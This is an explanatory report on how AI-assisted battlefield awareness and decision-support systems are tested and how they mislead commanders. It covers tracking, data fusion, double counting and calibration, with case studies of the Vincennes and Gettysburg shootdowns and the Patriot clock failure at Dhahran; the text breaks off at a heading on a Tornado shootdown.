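# AI in real-time battlefield awareness systems: how they are tested and how they mislead commanders

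## What these systems do and what testing them means

A battlefield awareness system is software that gathers reports from radars, cameras, radio receivers, satellites and soldiers and merges them into a single map. The map is continuously updated to show where friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians appear to be. Militaries usually call this map the common operating picture; "battlefield picture" is a plainer name. Commanders use it to decide where to send a patrol, which aircraft to warn off and what to fire at, and they may have only minutes or seconds to decide.

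Such software is a type of decision-support system. These systems inform or advise but leave the decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace them back to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees that specialists built by hand. Developers now train much of this software on data instead. One model detects vehicles in video, another translates intercepted speech, and a language model may draft the briefing.

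The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats hand-written rules as ordinary software that standard software tests can handle. Machine learning is harder to test because its outputs are difficult to predict, small changes in the input can flip them, and nobody can tell from the model's parameters why it produced a given output. A good result in one test is therefore weaker evidence of how the system will perform in a different situation.

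### From detection to track

Suppose a drone circling over a road films a truck heading east at 60 km/h. That information goes through eight steps before a commander acts on it: detection, time-stamping, matching to a track, fusion, identity labeling, display, recommendation and decision.

The software first detects objects by registering anything in the sensor's output, such as a radar echo or a patch of pixels, that stands out enough from the background. Raising the threshold for detection reduces false alarms from sheds and shadows but makes the software miss more trucks. Much of this detection now uses machine learning. Wood and colleagues list weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft among the objects that vision models can recognise in live feeds, and other models search sound, radar, seismic and radio data. An opponent can exploit such models with camouflage that would not confuse a human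 viewer, which the Department of Defense includes among "adversarial instances".

The report also needs a timestamp, which should record when the camera saw the truck. If a relay station substitutes the time it forwarded the message, or a clock runs slow, every later step will misplace the truck and nothing on the screen will look wrong. Even with a correct timestamp, the truck can move during the latency, which is the time between an event and its appearance on the user's screen. The resulting position error is speed multiplied by latency. A truck at 60 km/h covers a kilometre a minute, so with 90 seconds of latency it is 1.5 km from its symbol.

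Software can try to correct for this by moving the symbol forward along the last known heading. If the truck kept going straight, the symbol is now right. If the truck stopped, the symbol is 1.5 km ahead of it. If the truck turned left at a junction just after the drone saw it, the two are about 2.1 km apart, farther than if the software had not moved the symbol. A user who knows the speed and the age of the report, but not the direction, has to search a circle of about 7 square kilometres. A jet at 900 km/h covers the same 1.5 km in six seconds. Stale data, which was once correct but no longer describes the world, can cause these errors even when every component works as designed.

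The software then tries to match each new report to an object it is already tracking. It keeps a track for each object, a running record of position, speed, identity and history. It predicts where each object should be by now and attaches the new report to the track that fits best, or opens a new track if none does. Matching errors can make one truck show up as two on the map, or merge two trucks driving close together into one. When two vehicles pass each other at a crossroads, their tracks may swap, giving a bus the history and hostile label of a missile launcher. Latency makes these errors more likely because a report whose position is 1.5 km out of date may fit the wrong vehicle best.

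Engineers were testing for these faults long before the current wave of AI. Gertz (2002) measured how quickly an aircraft tracker recovered from wrong matches, how it responded to turns, how long it took to start a track and how many false alarms it raised. Learned models now track objects too. According to Wood and colleagues, MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, uses vision models to detect and track objects.

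### Fusion and double counting

Fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate. For a position, that typically means an average which gives more weight to the more precise sensor. For an identity, the standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the target is hostile, divided by its probability if the target is not. Suppose the odds that the truck is hostile start at 1 to 1, and the drone's report is four times as likely if the truck is hostile. The odds become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80.

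The same sighting can also reach the map by two routes. The drone's feed goes there directly, and a liaison officer copies the sighting into a written message that arrives a little later under another unit's name. If the software treats the two reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by four twice. The odds become 16 to 1, and the screen shows a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. The chance of a mistake seems to have dropped from one in five to one in seventeen, although nobody has learned anything new. A third route would raise the probability shown to 0.98.

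*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) gives two names engineers use for this failure: rumour propagation and data incest. It gets worse when units pass estimates back and forth. *State Estimation* (2026) works through a case in which two units have only one piece of original data between them. Each fuses whatever the other sends, and over repeated rounds the uncertainty they both report shrinks towards zero, although the estimate is no better than at the start. If a system treats two copies of a position with a typical error of 100 metres as independent, its stated error falls to 71 metres. With a hundred copies, it falls to 10 metres.

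One way to avoid counting the same information twice is to track where each piece came from, so that the software can recognise an old report under a new name. This is straightforward when the network branches like a tree or when every unit has a direct link to every other, and harder in between. When nobody knows how much two reports overlap, engineers can use deliberately cautious rules to combine them. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) explain in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that these rules avoid false certainty but discard some real information.

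The loss matters because a second report from the same source often adds information. An analyst who watches the drone's video may notice a detail that the software missed. If measurement errors are normally distributed and equal in size, k reports whose errors have correlation ρ carry exactly as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That number falls from three at a correlation of 0 to one at a correlation of 1, when the reports are copies.

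Language models now do some of this merging when they summarize messages, and Shao and colleagues tested how well they do it. They gave four commercial models 2,976 puzzles. In each, two sources sent three reports apiece about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and the prompt stated how much reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without extended reasoning, gave three copies of one report as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to count each source once helped Haiku with the copies but made the two best models worse on puzzles where the reports were independent. The task is harder in a command post, where nobody tells the software how much its sources overlap.

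### Labels, confidence and the screen

The track is then labeled friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. One long-used aid for identifying aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but getting no correct reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code.

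Trained classifiers also supply labels, and many attach a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the label is to be right. A vision model might label a shape "missile launcher" with a score of 0.90. The score's reliability depends on calibration, which is how closely confidence scores match the share of outputs that prove correct. If only 70 of 100 shapes given that label and score turn out to be launchers, the model is overconfident.

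Calibration can hold in the laboratory but fail in the field because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. For example, a detector trained on clear desert footage may have to process images of snow taken through a dirty lens. It can still report a score of 0.90, and the user cannot tell from the score alone that the calibration no longer holds.

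When a system labels tracks by threshold, a small error in probability can change the label. Suppose an operations room marks a track hostile, in red, when the probability that it is hostile passes 0.90. A truck at 0.80 stays "unknown", but if the software counts one sighting twice, the probability rises to 0.94 and the truck turns red.

Much of this history does not appear on the screen. Each symbol has a place, a shape and a colour, and the designers decide whether it also shows the age of the last report, the confidence score and the number of separate sources. A truck that a drone saw two seconds ago can look just like one that a satellite photographed forty minutes ago. AI agents, models that pursue a task over many steps with tools and stored memory, may soon also summarise the map for its readers. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026),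 written with the Brazilian armed forces in mind, describes an agent that would keep a running summary of the situation and flag changes such as a new contact. This would save staff a lot of reading, but an officer might never look at a change the agent left out.

### Recommendation and decision

Some systems only map the battlefield, while others also propose a course of action, a plan that assigns forces and steps to a military task. Older planning aids applied rules drawn from doctrine and expert knowledge, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes them as easy to interpret. Newer designs use AI to generate or rank the options. Errors from earlier steps carry over into the recommendation, and the planning step can add new ones, such as leaving out the best option. Wood and colleagues also warn of framing effects, in which the way options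 are displayed changes what people choose.

A person then makes the decision, which separates decision support from autonomous weapons. Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Having a person select the target does not guarantee that the information is good, because the same vision model could be used in either kind of system and make the same mistake in both.

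Human approval, which people often treat as a safety check, can catch the error only if the officer has information from outside the chain, such as a second sensor, a phone call to a nearby unit or knowledge of who uses that road. Usually the officer who approves looks at the same screen, which rests on the same reports. If that is all the officer has, the approval adds no evidence to the drone's sighting.

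The officer also needs to be able to act on a doubt. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists what this requires: a usable mental model of the system, awareness of the situation, authority to intervene, and time. Software can quickly use up that time. An officer who receives 40 recommendations an hour has 90 seconds for each, even with no other work to do.

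Even with time and good information, people may defer to a machine. Automation bias, which human-factors researchers have long documented, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt. For example, an officer might hear over the radio that a truck is carrying refugees, see a red symbol marking it as hostile, and approve the strike anyway. The Department of Defense uses the term more broadly, to cover people who consistently underrate automated systems as well as those who overrate them. A commander who dismisses a correct warning can also do harm, but the narrower meaning is more useful here because distrust and deference call for different remedies.

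A high rate of operator approval is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Richard and colleagues point out that the rate rises when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes routine. They propose that testers count the recommendations operators reject and record why.

### Kinds of test

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it serves its intended use. A system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a contract might require the map to refresh every five seconds, and tests might confirm that it does. But if the reports behind the map are 90 seconds old, each refresh shows an outdated position, and a commander cannot use the map to intercept a moving truck.

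The same distinction applies to a model's training data. In the Department of Defense's terms, verification establishes that the data are good enough to train a credible model, and validation establishes that they suit the mission and the environment. A hundred thousand correctly labelled pictures of vehicles in a desert might pass verification but fail validation for a war in a forest.

A developmental test takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check technical performance. An operational test puts the system in front of typical users under realistic conditions to see whether it works for their mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires representative users and a representative environment even for the cybersecurity part of an operational test. These may include maintainers, the help desk and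 other systems that exchange data with the one being tested.

A test's result can depend on who uses the system. The guidebook on AI testing recommends using ordinary soldiers to judge the quality of training, and warns against using engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews. Such crews know the system's quirks and work around faults that would stop a tired reservist.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) directs operational testers to keep an independent dataset that the developers never see. It shares no items with the training data and includes new kinds of examples to test how the model handles changed conditions. Testers must then examine the model again inside the complete system, together with the people who use it.

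### Three levels of measurement

The claim that a system is "95 per cent accurate" can mean very different things, and the figure usually describes a model on its own. The Department of Defense defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a particular dataset, precision as the share of positive outputs that are correct, and recall as the share of real positives that the model finds. Suppose 80 of 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers, and a model flags 50 vehicles, 40 of which are launchers. It also correctly leaves 910 other vehicles unflagged, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. Its precision is 80 per cent, but would be lower in an area with fewer launchers. Its recall is 50 per cent because it missed half the launchers.

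None of these numbers covers the steps after detection. If detection, time-stamping, matching, fusion and labelling are each correct for 95% of reports, and their errors are independent, all five are correct for only about 77% of reports. In practice the errors may cluster, which makes overall accuracy harder to predict from the accuracy of each step. Testers therefore have to measure the whole battlefield picture, for instance by fitting every vehicle on a training range with a position logger and comparing the logs with the screen.

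Testers then look for missing tracks, surplus tracks, wrong identities and misplaced symbols, and check whether two headquarters see the same thing. RAND, a US research organisation, has judged fused information by how complete, correct and current it is. For air defence, the US task force SIAP SE TF, which published *Single Integrated Air Picture Attributes*, produced a series of four technical reports on metrics for the shared air picture alone. This level needs its own measurements because the vision model's output can be correct while the symbol is wrong, as with the truck, whose symbol was 1.5 km off and the wrong colour.

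A correct picture does not ensure a good decision. Officers may overlook the one track that matters among four hundred, or see it too late. An experienced officer can also make a good decision from a wrong picture, by distrusting a symbol and calling to check it. Richard and colleagues therefore list information quality, the commander's situational awareness, decision quality and decision timeliness as separate criteria, alongside others such as whether operators' reliance on the system matches its performance. Testers can assess decisions by running the same scenario with and without the software, or by planting false tracks and counting how many the crew catches. The Department of Defense advises against relying on users' reports of their own awareness, and wants to know whether information stays understandable during realistic surges in workload.

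Decision quality is the hardest of the three to score. Officers can usually check whether a photograph contains a launcher, but even experienced ones can disagree about whether a strike, a delay or a request for more surveillance was the right response to the same map. A sound decision can also end badly. Trials with real crews are slow and expensive, and a crew that repeats a scenario already knows what it contains. Running a model overnight on ten thousand stored images is far easier, but it tests only the model and not the crew using it.

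Richard and colleagues separate testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria, and both from the decision to field a system. An explicit argument, called an assurance case, should link the evidence to a claim such as "safe for this use". The authority that makes the fielding decision is usually outside the test organisation, and it weighs the testers' judgment against operational need, cost and schedule. It may therefore field a system with faults the testers have already documented.

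## Two US Navy cruisers: Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis followed rules that people had written and used no machine learning, but like newer systems it detected objects, tracked them and showed officers a picture of the battlefield. It also recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew said they saw.

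Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), or Fogarty report, consists of his findings and comments from the senior officers who reviewed them.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on one of Vincennes's helicopters. At 0643 Greenwich time, shortly after 10 a.m. local time, the cruiser and a US frigate opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used.

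The table gives Greenwich times, and distances from Vincennes in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 900 feet, 47 miles away, sending a code of the kind civil aircraft use | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0649 | About 4,000 feet, 40 miles | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 0650 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles, still only the civil code | An operator reports the military code of an Iranian F-14 fighter, and another tags the track "F-14" on a large screen |
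| 0651 | About 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 0652 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | The captain holds fire |
| 0653 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Late in this minute, an operator begins to report a descent |
| 0654:05 | About 12,400 feet, just under 12 miles | The captain turns the firing key |
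| 0654:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles | The first missile hits |

Captain William Rogers learned of a possible air threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. The aircraft was closing at roughly six miles a minute. His own missiles were less likely to hit a target inside 10 miles, and Iran's air-launched Maverick missiles could reach 13 miles, so waiting for better information increased the risk to his ship. He held fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the supposed fighter.

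One gun had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor around him. The tapes also recorded button presses. One operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, and each request failed because an inexperienced officer had not finished authorising it. The officer kept pressing "engage" without first choosing a weapon, as the system required.

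### How the airliner became an F-14

Military aircraft can answer an IFF query in several modes. Iranian F-14s used a code in Mode II, a military mode, while any aircraft can answer in Mode III. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight.

The operator who reported the F-14 was using a separate IFF unit, which showed replies from a chosen range of distances. When he selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas, the unit was set to that distance. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had flown some six or seven miles, but the unit was still showing replies from around the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, though investigators never identified which one.

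This was a matching error, but Aegis's main software did not make it. That software tied each IFF reply to a track, and it never attached the military code to the airliner. The crew acted on a wrong match on a side display, although the ship's computers held the correct one.

Several people also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence team had independently reported an F-14. The team's operator denied it, but Fogarty thought the team probably had. One momentary reading and one disputed remark came to look like agreement across the room. People on a shared voice circuit can count a single sighting twice, as the software described in Section 1 does.

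A reused track number created another source of error. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported it over the data link as 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could call up the strike aircraft instead.

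One operator did call up track 4474, for five seconds, at 0652. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two members of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, when its real speed was about 380. The speeds they remembered may have come from 4474, but the Fogarty report does not make that connection. The other aircraft was also above 11,000 feet, so a glance at its altitude would not explain a report that the airliner was descending. The report found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, so the link did not swap the tracks. Investigators could not extract the data showing what the captain and his two chief advisers called up on their consoles.

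### The reported descent

The altitudes that reached the captain were correct until about 0653:45, some 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. Then the petty officer who passed track information over the internal voice circuit began to report that the aircraft was descending, but the tapes show that his console was displaying a steady climb. By the end he was shouting. Three others supported his report, though perhaps not independently.

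Fogarty offered several explanations. The petty officer may have read out only the distance, which falls as an aircraft approaches, and listeners may have taken it for altitude. He may have confused the two numbers on his console. Or he may have experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested this last explanation. It fits the evidence, but so do the two simpler ones.

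Several witnesses recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch or the impact. Fogarty concluded that one of them was remembering a reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Such an error could explain testimony that the aircraft was descending, but not what the captain heard before he fired.

The displays made mistakes more likely and harder to catch. The four screens facing the senior officers, each 42 inches square, could show each aircraft's position, course, speed and identity, but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared only on small console readouts, as a number with no rate of climb. To see that an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to look away from the large screens, read the number, remember it and compare it with a later reading. Rogers left such readings to his operators. His air-warfare adviser had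 a readout directly in front of him but passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the operators.

The adviser's screen also showed the 20-mile-wide civil air corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but the officers took that distance as a sign that it was not an airliner.

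The Vincennes crew were expecting an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airport during a sea battle. Standing orders required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The airliner was therefore under suspicion from takeoff. It was also late, so it did not match the timetable that officers checked.

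### The verdict on Vincennes and its critics

Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked very well and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. He recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF unit follow the selected track.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had been decisive. He argued that an attacker could also use a civil code and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He gave more weight to the gun battle, the aircraft's closing course and the unanswered warnings.

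The airliner's failure to answer the warnings was poor evidence of hostility, however. The report called their wording ambiguous because pilots could not tell which aircraft the ship was addressing, and said the airline crew was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency. USS Sides offers a partial check on Crowe's view. Its operators saw the civil code and the climb, and its captain decided the aircraft was no threat. But Flight 655 was due to pass Sides at a distance while flying straight towards Vincennes, so the captain of Sides had an easier decision.

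The Pentagon's first public account got several basic facts wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 mph and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor. The Pentagon later admitted the error but cleared the captain and crew, the newspaper reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

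Fogarty's account has its own critics. According to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran maintains that the United States fired recklessly after provoking Iranian forces. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, even though the investigation recorded that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the gun battle. Fogarty also worked for Central Command, whose task force commander had agreed to the shot.

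When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the blame as falling on the sailors, not on Aegis. The two can't be separated so cleanly, because the sailors knew the aircraft only through the equipment. Crowe partly conceded this when, after visiting a mock-up of the control room, he called for better displays that would separate crucial information from the rest.

### Research on decisions under stress

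The Navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris attribute its creation to the Vincennes disaster and to the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft hit by mistake. Researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated an Aegis control room, and in early work they analysed ten team runs through simulated scenarios.

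Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe the prototype displays that followed. They first tested experienced decision-makers on existing equipment, in busy peacekeeping scenarios close to shore, and found that it supported them poorly. In such settings, most aircraft are harmless and a crew has little time to identify one that isn't, which was the problem the Vincennes crew faced.

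The prototype had six modules and supported two ways of thinking. In recognition-primed decisions, an experienced officer matches a situation to a familiar pattern and acts on it. This is fast, but on Vincennes the familiar pattern was an attack. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer looks for a story that accounts for all the evidence. A display built for this could have put the climb and the civil code next to the F-14 label, making the conflict obvious.

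The baseline test showed that the old displays were a problem, but it did not show that the new ones improved decisions. TADMUS also produced training. McCarthy and colleagues describe an interactive course that sailors could take at their own pace, designed when budget cuts and smaller crews were moving more training onto ships.

### Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg was protecting the carrier against missiles and drones from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of the other jet.

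Gettysburg had three main electronic aids for telling which aircraft were friendly: Mode 5 IFF, which uses encrypted replies; Link 16, a data link over which aircraft and ships report their positions and share tracks; and Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that all three had known problems. The log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shooting. In the last five hours before it, the IFF system failed and the crew reset it five times without telling their superiors.

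The faults were intermittent. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who described old IFF returns on the screen, missing Mode 5 returns and IFF replies that did not match the shared radar tracks. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had limited its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

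The people on watch did not know that the IFF system was failing, and the failure made a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose a working system gets replies from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft and from no missiles. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply. If the system is dead, it gets no replies from either, so a missing reply doesn't help distinguish them. A crew that believes the dead system is working will still treat a missing reply as nearly conclusive evidence of a missile.

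The rules of engagement could make that mistake lethal. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO opinion piece published before the investigation was released, argues that ships under such heavy attack were expected to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly.

Gettysburg's crew also lacked practice with the carrier, whose officers controlled the fighters and had to coordinate with the cruiser. According to TWZ, the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It returned to the group three days before the shooting. Although Gettysburg directed the group's air and missile defence, air-wing staff could not recall anyone from its air-defence team attending the planning rehearsal. Shukla writes that the cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for defensive fighters and the distances at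 which ship and aircraft would hand over targets.

That night the Houthis responded to American air strikes sooner than expected, and the carrier reassigned some strike jets to air defence. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this surprised him. His crew had been defending the group for hours, and it was almost 2 a.m. local time. Fatigue plausibly contributed, but the published findings put more weight on training and teamwork.

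By then the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two tracks appeared at about 2323 Greenwich time, the crew first tagged them "unknown" and then took them for anti-ship missiles. Shukla places the radio call announcing the first shot at 2324, while Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts the launches between 2325 and 2326. The captain had roughly one to two minutes to decide. The first jet was approaching the carrier at 300 knots and 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's controllers.

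At 2325, almost immediately after the mistake, the strike group's lawyer on the carrier saw friendly tracks where the picture had shown a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The officer supervising the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects, so silence from the carrier counted as consent. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

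### The Navy's account of Gettysburg

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, nearly a year after the shooting. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes its finding that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigation also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had already removed the captain from command. The admiral who signed off on the report wrote that he himself had failed to assess the strike group's total risk.

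The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames the shooting on too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the IFF system or faulty software. But Navy officers told TWZ and other news outlets that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shooting and had begun 15 training initiatives.

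Central Command's first announcement was also incomplete, mentioning only the jet that Gettysburg hit (Fortune, 2024). The following month, the Navy's second-ranking officer acknowledged that the ship had fired on more than one jet and promised to apply the lessons (Breaking Defense, 2025). Some aircrew were unconvinced, complaining that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat or taking responsibility, according to Air Force Times.

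The Navy withheld names, punishments and many conclusions from the published investigation. Navy officials said that commanders had held those involved to account and had no duty to publish the results. Withholding these details may be fair to individual sailors, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the Navy has corrected the right problems.

### What had changed since 1988

By 2024 the Navy had better tools for recognising its own aircraft, and the published findings on Gettysburg mention neither a badly aimed IFF unit nor a false report that an aircraft was descending. Much of the report is blacked out, so this is weak evidence that the fixes of 1988 worked. The newer tools might not have saved Flight 655, because Mode 5 and Link 16 identify friendly military aircraft and an airliner uses neither.

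The two crews were under much the same pressures. Each had just been fighting an attack and expected another. Each captain relied on a small team that passed on a mistaken identification, and both worked under command by negation. Both ships fired despite doubts. An officer on Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and on the night of the Gettysburg shooting, calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Shukla finds a similar lack of shared planning behind the Patriot missile battery's shooting down of a British jet in 2003.

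The two ships had different technical faults. On Vincennes the fused track was right, but a side display misled the crew and the main display hid the evidence that could have corrected them. On Gettysburg the data was unreliable, and the people using it did not know. Judgement failed in both cases, because nobody checked a claim that other available information contradicted.

The two investigations nevertheless reached opposite verdicts on the captains, partly because they used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information that reached him, while the later investigation judged the Gettysburg's captain by all the information available to him. Rogers would be harder to defend under the second standard, because a console beside him showed the correct altitude.

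On the day Vincennes shot down an airliner, it would have done well on a test that compared Aegis's tracks with the true positions of aircraft. Gettysburg could have passed an IFF test whenever the system was working. To expose Gettysburg's weakness, testers would have had to run an exercise with the carrier's jets in the air, let the IFF system fail without warning, and see whether the crew noticed before choosing a target. The strike group had little chance to learn such things for itself. One of its officials told investigators he would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days.

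## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Sailors on the two cruisers decided whether an aircraft was a threat, but in Patriot, the US Army's mobile air and missile defence system, a computer classifies each track, and in one mode it also fires unless an operator stops it. Like Aegis, it followed rules that people had written. A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers, and a battalion headquarters usually coordinates six batteries. Engineers designed the system to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and upgrades from 1988 onwards let it attack short-range ballistic missiles as well. A battery failed to fire at an incoming missile in 1991, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

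### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to a rounding error in Alpha Battery's computer, which had been running for more than 100 hours.

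Patriot's radar first searches with a wide beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the software uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then looks only inside a small window around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the software filters out the missile and loses track of it.

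The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, starting from zero at each restart. To predict a position, the software had to convert that count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. If the computer cuts it off after 23 binary places, it becomes 0.0999999046, which is too small by about 95 billionths. GAO does not print this constant, but it reproduces the errors GAO lists:

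100 hours = 360,000 seconds = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 s = 0.3433 s

0.3433 s × 2,000 m/s = 687 m

The speed of 2,000 metres per second is the one implied by GAO's table. Its text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Israeli recordings show how much such a shift mattered, because they put the gate off centre by 20 per cent of its width after eight hours. The error grows in proportion to running time, so the rest follows:

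| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the range gate has shifted by 50 per cent, the incoming missile is at its edge and Patriot can no longer track it. Alpha Battery had passed that point more than three days earlier.

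A slow clock does not necessarily cause this by itself. If the software subtracts one time from another and both have the same error, the error almost cancels. The times that Patriot compared presumably had different errors, though GAO does not explain how.

The Army had planned for Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, against aircraft flying at up to 1,500 mph. After four hours the clock error is 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at that top speed travels nine metres in that time. A test built on those assumptions would not have revealed a problem. In Saudi Arabia and Israel the batteries stayed in place for weeks and faced much faster targets. The only endurance test GAO mentions took place after the attack.

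The Army received a warning on 11 February, when data from Israeli commanders' portable recorders reached the Patriot project office. US commanders had left their own recorders switched off, fearing that they might shut the system down. Officials at the project office assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February, but never worked out how long a battery could run before it failed. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. If they had given a limit of 20 hours, Alpha Battery would have known to restart its computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

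### A Tornado classified as a missile

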